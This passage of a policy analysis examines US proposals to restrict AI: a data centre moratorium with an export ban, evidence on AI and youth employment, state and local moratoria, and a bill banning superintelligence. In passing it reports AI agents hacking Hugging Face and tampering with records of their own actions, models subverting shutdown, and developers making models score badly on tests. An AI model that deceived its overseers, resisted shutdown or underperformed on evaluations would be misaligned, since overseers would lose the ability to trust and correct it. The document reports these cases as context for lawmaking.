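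Probably no country would qualify at first. The EU's AI Act neither requires a regulator's approval before release nor shares out AI companies' wealth. China makes companies register public chatbots before launch, which is closer to the approval system in the bill, but it doesn't allow independent unions.

The United States would also fail the test, so the Commerce Department would have no American statute to compare with a foreign one, only the bill's list of aims. The bill does not define how close a "comparable" law must be or set out a way for countries to apply for recognition, so a strict administration could exclude every country, while one that favoured exports could accept any ally with an AI law.

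The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, presents the export ban as a way to promote global coordination on AI safety. Other governments would have a strong reason to pass such laws if that were the only way to get American chips. But they might be reluctant to copy rules that the United States had not adopted itself, and the ban would give them a reason to buy from Huawei instead.

The export ban and the construction halt would also reinforce each other. If installing newer chips counted as upgrading, Nvidia could sell AI chips in the US only as like-for-like replacements, and could sell almost none abroad. The bill would then nearly halt new computing capacity worldwide that depends on American chips. That goes much further than its title suggests, and would cost the chip industry a lot of money.

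### Checking what a chip is for

The bill defines computing hardware as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product that contains integrated circuits. That covers nearly all electronics, including washing machines. Only the hardware's intended use would limit the export restrictions, so a school in Kenya could still import laptops.

The use is fairly obvious for an H100. But a memory chip or a network switch might end up in a bank's computers or an AI cluster, and the manufacturer often sells to a distributor without knowing which. Exporters and officials usually check a buyer's intended use in three steps:

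1. The exporter gets a statement from the buyer about who will use the goods and for what.
2. The exporter looks for warning signs, such as a new company with no experience of running data centres.
3. Officials visit some buyers after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be.

Such checks can fail even for large, expensive AI systems, as when Nvidia could not fully account for the chips of the Singapore company Megaspeed. They would be far less reliable for parts that factories ship by the million. The Commerce Department would probably have to presume that any chip above a certain performance level was for AI, and act on other chips only when a seller knew or ignored their real use. The sponsors' summary describes a narrower ban like this, on "advanced AI chips and computing hardware" from the United States, but courts would apply the bill's wording.

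That wording could also disrupt American supply chains. Suppose a factory in Arizona makes a processor for an AI data centre and sends it for packaging to Taiwan, which has no comparable laws. Read literally, the ban would block the shipment even if the finished chip were coming back to replace a broken one in Texas.

### The case for a halt

The best argument for the bill is that AI companies would no longer benefit from delay in Congress. At present, they can keep building while Congress does nothing. Sanders said that Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that the largest technology companies were expected to spend at least $700 billion on AI infrastructure and development in 2026.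 If these companies could not build until Congress acted, their lobbyists, who are among the most powerful in Washington, would want an AI law.

A construction halt is also simpler than a compute threshold because officials don't have to measure a training run or predict what a model will be able to do. The United States could start alone, since most of the world's AI computing power is there. Slower growth in capacity would limit the size of new models and the number of agents that companies can run, which matters for safety and jobs.

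The bill would stop American construction without waiting for other countries to act, but two of the industry leaders quoted in its findings made their support for slowing down conditional on others joining. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did the same.

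### Scarce capacity and higher prices

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). The bill would still allow ordinary data centres that met neither of its tests, but many large cloud sites handle AI alongside other work and could not expand.

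A shortage would make existing data centres more valuable. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could charge more for it, and new competitors could not build their own. This is a serious drawback for a bill meant to stop the owners of big technology companies from taking most of the gains. But higher prices would also make agents more expensive to run, which could slow the replacement of workers. Congress could tax the extra profits, though the bill includes no such tax.

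The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek, in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), that a national moratorium was a "blunt and economically costly response" to rising electricity bills. He would instead make developers pay for the extra power generation and transmission they need. That would be better targeted if bills were the only problem, but it would not address unsafe models or lost jobs.

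### ControlAI's objection

The bill's critics also include people who fear human extinction from AI. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humanity. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI oppose a ban on new data centres that applies only in the United States.

Leahy and Alfour argue that such a ban would not stop companies from building superintelligence, because they could use existing data centres and spend more on better algorithms instead of building new American sites. They cite an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of that fall, so the figures overstate the savings from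 better algorithms. The general point still holds, because laboratories could also outbid other customers for existing computing power. Laboratories used less than half of it in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

American companies could also build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies could continue regardless. This is a strong objection to a construction ban alone, but a much weaker one to Sanders's bill, because its export section would keep American chips out of those new sites. The bill would not stop Chinese companies from using Huawei's chips.

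Leahy and Alfour also call the ban "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, the chips, models and other tools used to build it. They would welcome a unilateral ban on superintelligence, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it. But chips and existing models have military, scientific and economic uses, so a country that gives them up alone becomes weaker. They favour an international agreement whose limits would take effect only after enough countries had joined, with inspections and penalties such as export controls for countries that refused.

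The longer a halt lasted, the more it would weaken the United States. About seven times as much AI computing power has gone to the United States as to China since 2022. If the American total stayed the same while China's grew 2.6-fold a year, the world's recent rate, China would catch up in about two years. It would probably take longer without American chips. A halt of a few months would therefore pose a modest risk. But the bill sets no time limit, and Congress could easily need more than two years to agree on a list of laws that includes one to share out AI companies' wealth.

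When asked in March whether the bill could give China an advantage, Ocasio-Cortez said that development could continue once companies supplied their own energy and stopped relying on the public to pay for infrastructure. Her answer did not address what China might do in the meantime.

### State and local moratoria

While the federal bill was pending, states and towns imposed their own limits, mainly because of data centres' electricity and water use, pollution and noise. New York was the first state to act. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul suspended certain state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, enough to power about 36,000 H100 chips. The suspension will last until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes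 that the order has no fixed deadline.

The order covers new sites and expansions, but not local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to Quartz (2026). A state bill with stringent rules for data centres was still on its way to Hochul on 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April.

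Texas followed in August, when Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centres to join the state's power grid until officials had audited them (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). He extended the pause to environmental permits in September. But two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after a moratorium order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

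By October nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). On 3 November voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The measures they approved included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

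These votes have had little effect on construction so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that local moratoria were likely to delay only three, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that most of the moratoria do not apply to the project's site, permit or timeline. The count excludes the Texas pause on environmental permits. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data centres to come online in 2027, and the delayed capacity equals about 6 percent of that.

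A national halt would close many of these gaps, since it would stop projects that already had permits and prevent developers from moving projects to a neighbouring county. But the local votes are weak evidence that Americans want to restrict AI itself, because someone who votes against a noisy data centre nearby may be happy for a company to build it elsewhere.

### Prospects in Congress

The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it, in a story PBS ran as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Senate sent Sanders's bill to the Commerce Committee and had taken no further action by late August. The House version started with nine Democratic cosponsors besides Ocasio-Cortez and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee.

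The bill's chances improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House members called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely decides which bills reach the House floor. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for a data centre moratorium the week before, though his proposal is separate from Sanders's bill.

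The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. In the new Congress they would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump, whose administration promotes data centre construction, could veto the bill.

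## Job losses as a reason for restriction

Sanders's bill would halt data centre construction until, among other things, policies were in place to prevent AI from displacing workers. The argument for restricting AI to protect jobs combines four claims:

1. Agents will become able to do most office work, and employers will use them for it.
2. Agents will displace people faster than the economy creates new jobs.
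3. Governments will fail to compensate those people later, because by then the owners of AI companies will have most of the money and political influence.
4. Slowing AI down would therefore leave workers better off.

Someone could accept the first two claims and still oppose restriction, either because taxes and benefits could share out the gains or because limits on chips and agents would not save the jobs.

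### The forecasts

Sanders quotes several business leaders in his bill who expect AI to replace a large share of workers:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Early 2025 | People "won't be needed for most things" within a decade | 2035 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2026 to May 2030 |
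| Jim Farley, Ford | Mid-2025 | AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade | 2035 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Early 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar work in 12 to 18 months | 2027 |

None of these deadlines has fully passed. When the earliest date in Amodei's range passed, entry-level office jobs had not fallen by anywhere near half. But his range runs to 2030, and he said only that it "could" happen. In a June 2026 essay, he still thought AI might disrupt the labour market much more than earlier technologies did, and perhaps for longer, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

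### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do or help with. It compares how employment in each group changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

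They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore below where it would have been if it had kept pace by

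1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent.

The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand Claude a whole task, and was flat or rising where users mainly get help with work they still do themselves. This fits the concern that agents will replace workers, since agents complete whole tasks.

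### France and Canada

In France, hiring of young people has also fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, examined permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and the gap narrowed with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

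Occupations exposed to AI now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year into permanent jobs. AI cannot explain the whole drop, because hiring in other occupations also fell, by 7.5 percent. The same percentage drop in the exposed occupations would have meant about 20,000 fewer hires. The remaining drop of about 55,000 must be due to AI or something else particular to those occupations.

Young people also left permanent jobs less often. Departures fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the least exposed, which partly offset the fall in hiring. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

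There is less evidence of an effect in Canada. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30 and for people without a degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The weaker growth for people without a degree would be surprising if AI were the main cause, because the most exposed jobs tend to require one.

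Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became widely available, but hiring fell both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that are not, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. Almost 90 percent of the firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. A later Statistics Canada study of youth hiring also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline, according to MoneySense's November article *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

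### Layoffs and construction jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total US layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month.

The count depends on what companies choose to say. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, notes that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Other employers may replace people with AI without saying so. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI, the group in which the American and French studies found the largest change.

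Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. On these figures, building data centres has added more jobs than companies say AI has removed. However, most of the new jobs go to people other than those who lost work, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. A construction halt would end many of these jobs immediately, while any protection for office workers would come later.

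### Why the cause is hard to establish

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that studies like the American one combine employment records with a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. The rating estimates what AI could do in a job, not whether any employer has used it that way. Other changes that affected exposed occupations at about the same time can also be mistaken for effects of AI.

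The fall in hiring has other possible causes besides AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, as technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, point out that vacancies in jobs exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work gives employers less reason to hire young people, presumably because beginners are harder to train at a distance.

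Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. Before adjustment, young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The gap was 17.8 points after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates, 15.2 after adjusting for remote work, and 9.1 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. With all three adjustments together, it was 8.0 points, and a gap of zero was within the margin of error.

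The education result could mean that graduate jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean that AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, because the jobs exposed to AI are largely graduate jobs.

Two other reasons for caution are that some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the difference between the two sources is mostly in education, health care and public administration. However, the employment gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so rates are a poor explanation for its recent growth.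 Researchers using other data have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

AI probably accounts for some of the fall in entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet say how much. These figures are also of little use for predicting how the newest agents will affect jobs, because the French data end in March 2026 and the American data in June, and companies take time to reorganise work around a new tool.

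### Whether restrictions would protect jobs

A limit on training would not stop companies from adopting existing models. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not prevent this use or the resulting job losses. It would protect jobs that existing models cannot do but better ones could, which may be most of the jobs at risk if the forecasts are right.

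Restricting chips would make AI work more expensive, but the price would have to rise a lot to save jobs. Suppose an hour of an employee's time costs $40 and an agent can do the same work for $2. If scarce chips doubled the agent's price to $4, it would still cost a tenth as much as the employee. Doubling the price saves a job only if the agent previously cost more than half as much as the employee.

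The effect might not last, either. If running costs kept falling ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's estimates, the decline would offset a doubling in price in about four months. Costs would presumably fall more slowly if governments also restricted new chips and research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

If one country restricted AI agents, employers abroad could go on automating. DG Trésor warns that France could lose competitiveness, and wants the government to help firms adopt AI. This objection to restriction is strongest for work that can easily be done in another country. If American limits made agents expensive, an insurer in Ohio could send its claims to a foreign company that used them, and the Ohio clerks would lose their jobs anyway. The objection is weaker for nurseries and restaurants, which face much less foreign competition.

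Rules requiring a person to approve an agent's actions would keep some people employed, but perhaps not many. One employee can supervise several agents, and Claude Code's users approve nearly every request they see.

The best argument for restriction is that it would give workers and governments more time to adjust. Suppose 7 percent of the people in an occupation retire or change careers each year. If AI halved the need for workers over ten years, employers could stop hiring without dismissing anyone. If this took only five years, about 30 percent would have left on their own, and employers would have to dismiss another 20 percent of the original workforce. A slower change would prevent these dismissals, but young people would still be unable to enter the occupation. Governments would also have longer to prepare, though this would help only if they used the time.

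### Helping workers directly

Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes several economic measures, including wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. The United States has tried this for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $45,000 would have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second.

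He also suggests tax incentives for companies that retain their staff, better data on job losses caused by AI, and possibly a universal basic income or universal capital accounts. A basic income pays everyone a regular sum, while a capital account gives everyone investments, so people would gain as companies grew even if their wages did not rise. Axios notes that Anthropic's ideas go far beyond anything Washington is seriously considering, which somewhat supports the claim that compensation will come too late.

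Wage insurance and retention incentives would also fail to help the people worst affected according to the 2026 studies. A 22-year-old who never got a first job has no previous wage to insure and no employer to retain her. Retention incentives could also waste a lot of money, because companies in both the American and French studies were already losing fewer young workers than before. A subsidy for hiring beginners would be better targeted, though it would also pay for some hires that companies would have made anyway.

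DG Trésor wants the government to help affected workers move into other occupations. That works if people can tell which occupations will last, because someone who expects AI to take their next job too has little reason to spend two years training for it.

Trade unions have mostly asked for a say in how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America won a contract in 2023 that prohibits film and television studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. In 2024 Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law that would require employers to consult staff before using AI for important decisions about them, and give staff the right to have a person review those decisions. Dockworkers on the US East Coast ratified a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated port equipment.

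Union contracts that limit automation can protect particular jobs without controlling any chips, and the union can enforce them because its members can see whether the employer complies. They do little for workers without a union, who include most American office staff. They also can't stop a rival with no such contract from automating and taking the business.

### Using unrest over automation to win a ban

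In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, the University of Oslo philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred start from the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. They suggest that anger over lost jobs could win a lasting ban on advanced AI. This reverses the usual labour argument, because they treat job losses mainly as a means to a ban.

They are responding to *AI Survival Stories*, another paper in the same journal. In it, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing AI accidents may backfire, because people are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do harm. If safety researchers prevent the small accidents, the public may stay complacent until a catastrophe. It might therefore be better to let some accidents happen and use them as warnings to win support for a ban.

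Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt it would work, because companies can describe a small accident as a fault they know how to fix, and a very large one may come too late. There may also be no warning at all if a dangerous system appears safe until it is powerful enough to act openly. The Hugging Face breach partly supports their view, since OpenAI responded with technical fixes and no ban followed.

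Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Sterri and Skjelbred expect it to lead unions, small businesses and others who take little interest in AI safety to support restrictions, and they think labour movements could coordinate across borders better than a few safety organisations can. The job losses would have to be fast to have this effect, though. If jobs disappear gradually, new ones appear, governments buy off the discontented, and workers blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date.

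For this reason they suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write.

They concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious" but consider it less dubious than allowing accidents, because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines. That comparison is weak. As they say themselves, people accept automation largely because it makes almost everyone richer in the long run. A campaign that speeds up automation in order to stop it would impose the job losses and prevent the gains that were supposed to justify them. Opposing a basic income would also harm people who had already lost their jobs, which goes beyond letting a company replace them.

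The practical risks are also serious. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise tensions between countries and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Any of these could make an international ban harder to reach. The campaign would also need some people to speed up automation while others led workers' protests against it, and if this became public, the workers would have good reason to feel deceived.

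One objection to slowing automation from the start is that the policy would attract little support before workers felt threatened. Another is that, even if it succeeded, investors could keep funding research while the public used only older systems. Once the limits were lifted, companies would release much stronger models all at once, creating greater safety risks and a larger shock to jobs. The second objection is a good one against rules that cover only the use of agents, but it is weaker against limits on training, which would also restrict research.

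Another difficulty is that AI could become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need revenue from each generation of models to fund the next, so widespread automation should come first. The 2026 Hugging Face breach counts against their answer, because it happened while American payroll data still showed no widespread job losses.

The job losses that researchers have found also do not suit this strategy, because a company that hires fewer graduates each year dismisses nobody, and the people it turns away do not know one another or whether AI was the reason. Public anxiety may still turn into opposition in another way. Amodei thinks the protests against data centres largely express wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, fear of losing jobs is already leading to local limits on AI infrastructure, without anyone making the losses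 worse.

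## The US bill to ban superintelligence and the argument about China

In September 2026 Sanders turned from jobs and data centres to the danger that people could lose control of AI. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Critics object that its terms are vague and that China would keep developing AI anyway.

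The sponsors gave their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. They pointed to the Hugging Face breach and to admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their AI had also hacked other companies' systems. They also quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause the scaling of its models or delay releasing them if they outpaced its safeguards, and similar promises Meta and OpenAI made in 2025. The sponsors accused all three companies of taking no "meaningful steps" to keep their word. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the breach, though the hold was voluntary and OpenAI could lift it at any time.

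### What would count as superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill itself uses a stricter definition, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a stricter definition than either.

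| Definition | Compared with people, the AI is | At |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary | As good or better | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Text of the bill | Better | Most domains or tasks |
| Scher and colleagues | Substantially better | All cognitive tasks |

Suppose a model was better than people at 20 of 100 kinds of mental work, equally good at 40 and worse at the other 40. It would probably count as superintelligent under the summary, because it matches or exceeds people at 60 kinds, but it would not under the bill's text, because it exceeds them at only 20.

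Whether models on sale in 2026 fall under either version depends largely on which people a court compares them with. Few adults can translate a contract, find a bug in a payroll program and explain a blood test. A leading model can attempt all three and would usually do better than an untrained person, so it might qualify even under the bill's stricter wording. It would be much less likely to qualify if the court compared it with a translator, a programmer and a doctor.

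Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is close to the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and is just as hard to test safely. The summary adds that disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and might take only a large enough disinformation campaign.

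### The ban on warning signs

Another part of the bill makes much of this uncertainty irrelevant. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits and that a system needs only one of them to be illegal. The traits include the ability to:

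- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions.

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Models already in use seem to have several of these traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, their bill would outlaw those models.

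The bill covers models that automate AI research and models that "greatly accelerate" it. The sponsors could answer that a model automates research only if it can do the whole job, from choosing a question to training the improved model, but an agent that writes some of the code could still fall into the second category. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and development. A court could reasonably decide that the models used in that work greatly accelerated it.

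The deception trait is broader still, because almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game or play a character who lies. A workable law would have to distinguish this from the deception by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which tampered with records of their own actions. It could, for instance, cover only models that mislead the people responsible for supervising them.

The ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, including for internal use. It would therefore have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind the July breach, which a law covering only product releases would have missed. But "possess" could also cover a student with an open-weight model on a laptop. An open-weight model has already hacked several versions of a web browser in a controlled test, so a model that anyone can download today may have a trait the bill forbids.

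An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), avoids this problem by counting a system as superintelligent only if it exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, "all of the characteristics" on its list. This rule is much less likely to cover an ordinary coding agent. It could also apply too late, because a system that lacks only one of the traits might still be dangerous.

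### The pause and the new department

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would perform that many operations in about 23 days. The limit is ten times the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. It would probably stop every leading company's next flagship model.

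Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to "medical breakthroughs". Companies could keep training smaller models, provided they had none of the forbidden traits. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about a ninth of the compute after two years. During a long pause, the bill would therefore allow more capable models each year unless Congress lowered the compute limit.

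According to Stan, the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition would be easier to meet than those in Sanders's data centre bill, which would require Congress to pass a programme of laws on safety, jobs and energy. But the president could shorten the pause by filling the department quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

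Congress has created departments quickly before. It passed the law establishing the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department was operating within months because it mostly took over existing agencies. The AI department would have far fewer existing staff to absorb, and it would compete for specialists with companies that pay much more.

After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would go through these steps:

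1. It would obtain a charter from the department.
2. It would submit its plans before starting to develop a system.
3. The department would monitor the system for dangerous capabilities throughout its life, and supervise the removal of any it found.
4. The company would need final approval before releasing the system to the public.

An advisory board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

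The summary's examples of dangerous capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Some harmful behaviour is fairly easy to reduce by training a model to refuse, but the model keeps the ability, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can train the refusals away. Removing the ability is harder, because a model finds security holes with much the same knowledge of software that it uses to repair them. If the department insisted on complete removal, companies might have to make their models worse at programming in general.

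Removing a capability under supervision is also hard to reconcile with the ban on possessing a system that has it. A developer who finds in testing that a new model can hack has already built an illegal system. Companies would have a strong reason to test less unless the law protected those who promptly reported what they found.

### Prison and forced dissolution

People who violated the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains is forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

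The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. Including recklessness makes sense because a company could otherwise avoid blame by never testing its models. A manager who had read about the Hugging Face breach and still ran a similar test without monitoring would have trouble claiming not to have known the risk.

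But a penalty this severe needs a clear offence, and the definitions don't provide one. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, an engineer who improves a model's programming skills may not know whether the result "could lead to" superintelligence, and experts would disagree about it in court. Cautious companies would then avoid even work that is probably legal, while bolder ones would gamble that prosecutors could not prove a case. Defining the forbidden abilities by scores on published tests would be fairer, although developers could train their models to do badly on those tests.

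Dissolving a company also does not remove copies of its models that other people already have. Hospitals, banks and government offices may depend on a large AI company's products, so a government would hesitate to dissolve the company except in an extreme case. A law that also imposed large fines would therefore probably deter more violations.

### Narrower bills

Other lawmakers have proposed powers that would leave most AI development alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran planned to introduce in the House on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading AI company to shut down or slow a model the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut their systems down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises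 alarms* (2026).

The proposal needs no definition of superintelligence, and it would authorize by statute what the Commerce Department did in June by stretching export law. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the danger first. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, about a week after the worst of it, so an official with a kill switch would not have known to use it. A kill switch would also not work on computers that the company does not control.

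In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that Sanders and Casar's existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The hard part of a narrower bill on AI agents that improve AI would also be defining what it bans. An agent that fixes one bug in a company's training software has improved AI slightly, and a ban on that would outlaw much of the industry's daily work. If the ban covered only research with no people involved, companies could easily satisfy it by having someone click "approve". Lawmakers could instead limit how much of a company's computing power its agents may use for AI research, which inspectors could at least measure. A clear advantage of the narrower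 bill over the larger one is that it could restrict what people do with a model rather than outlaw the model for what it is able to do.

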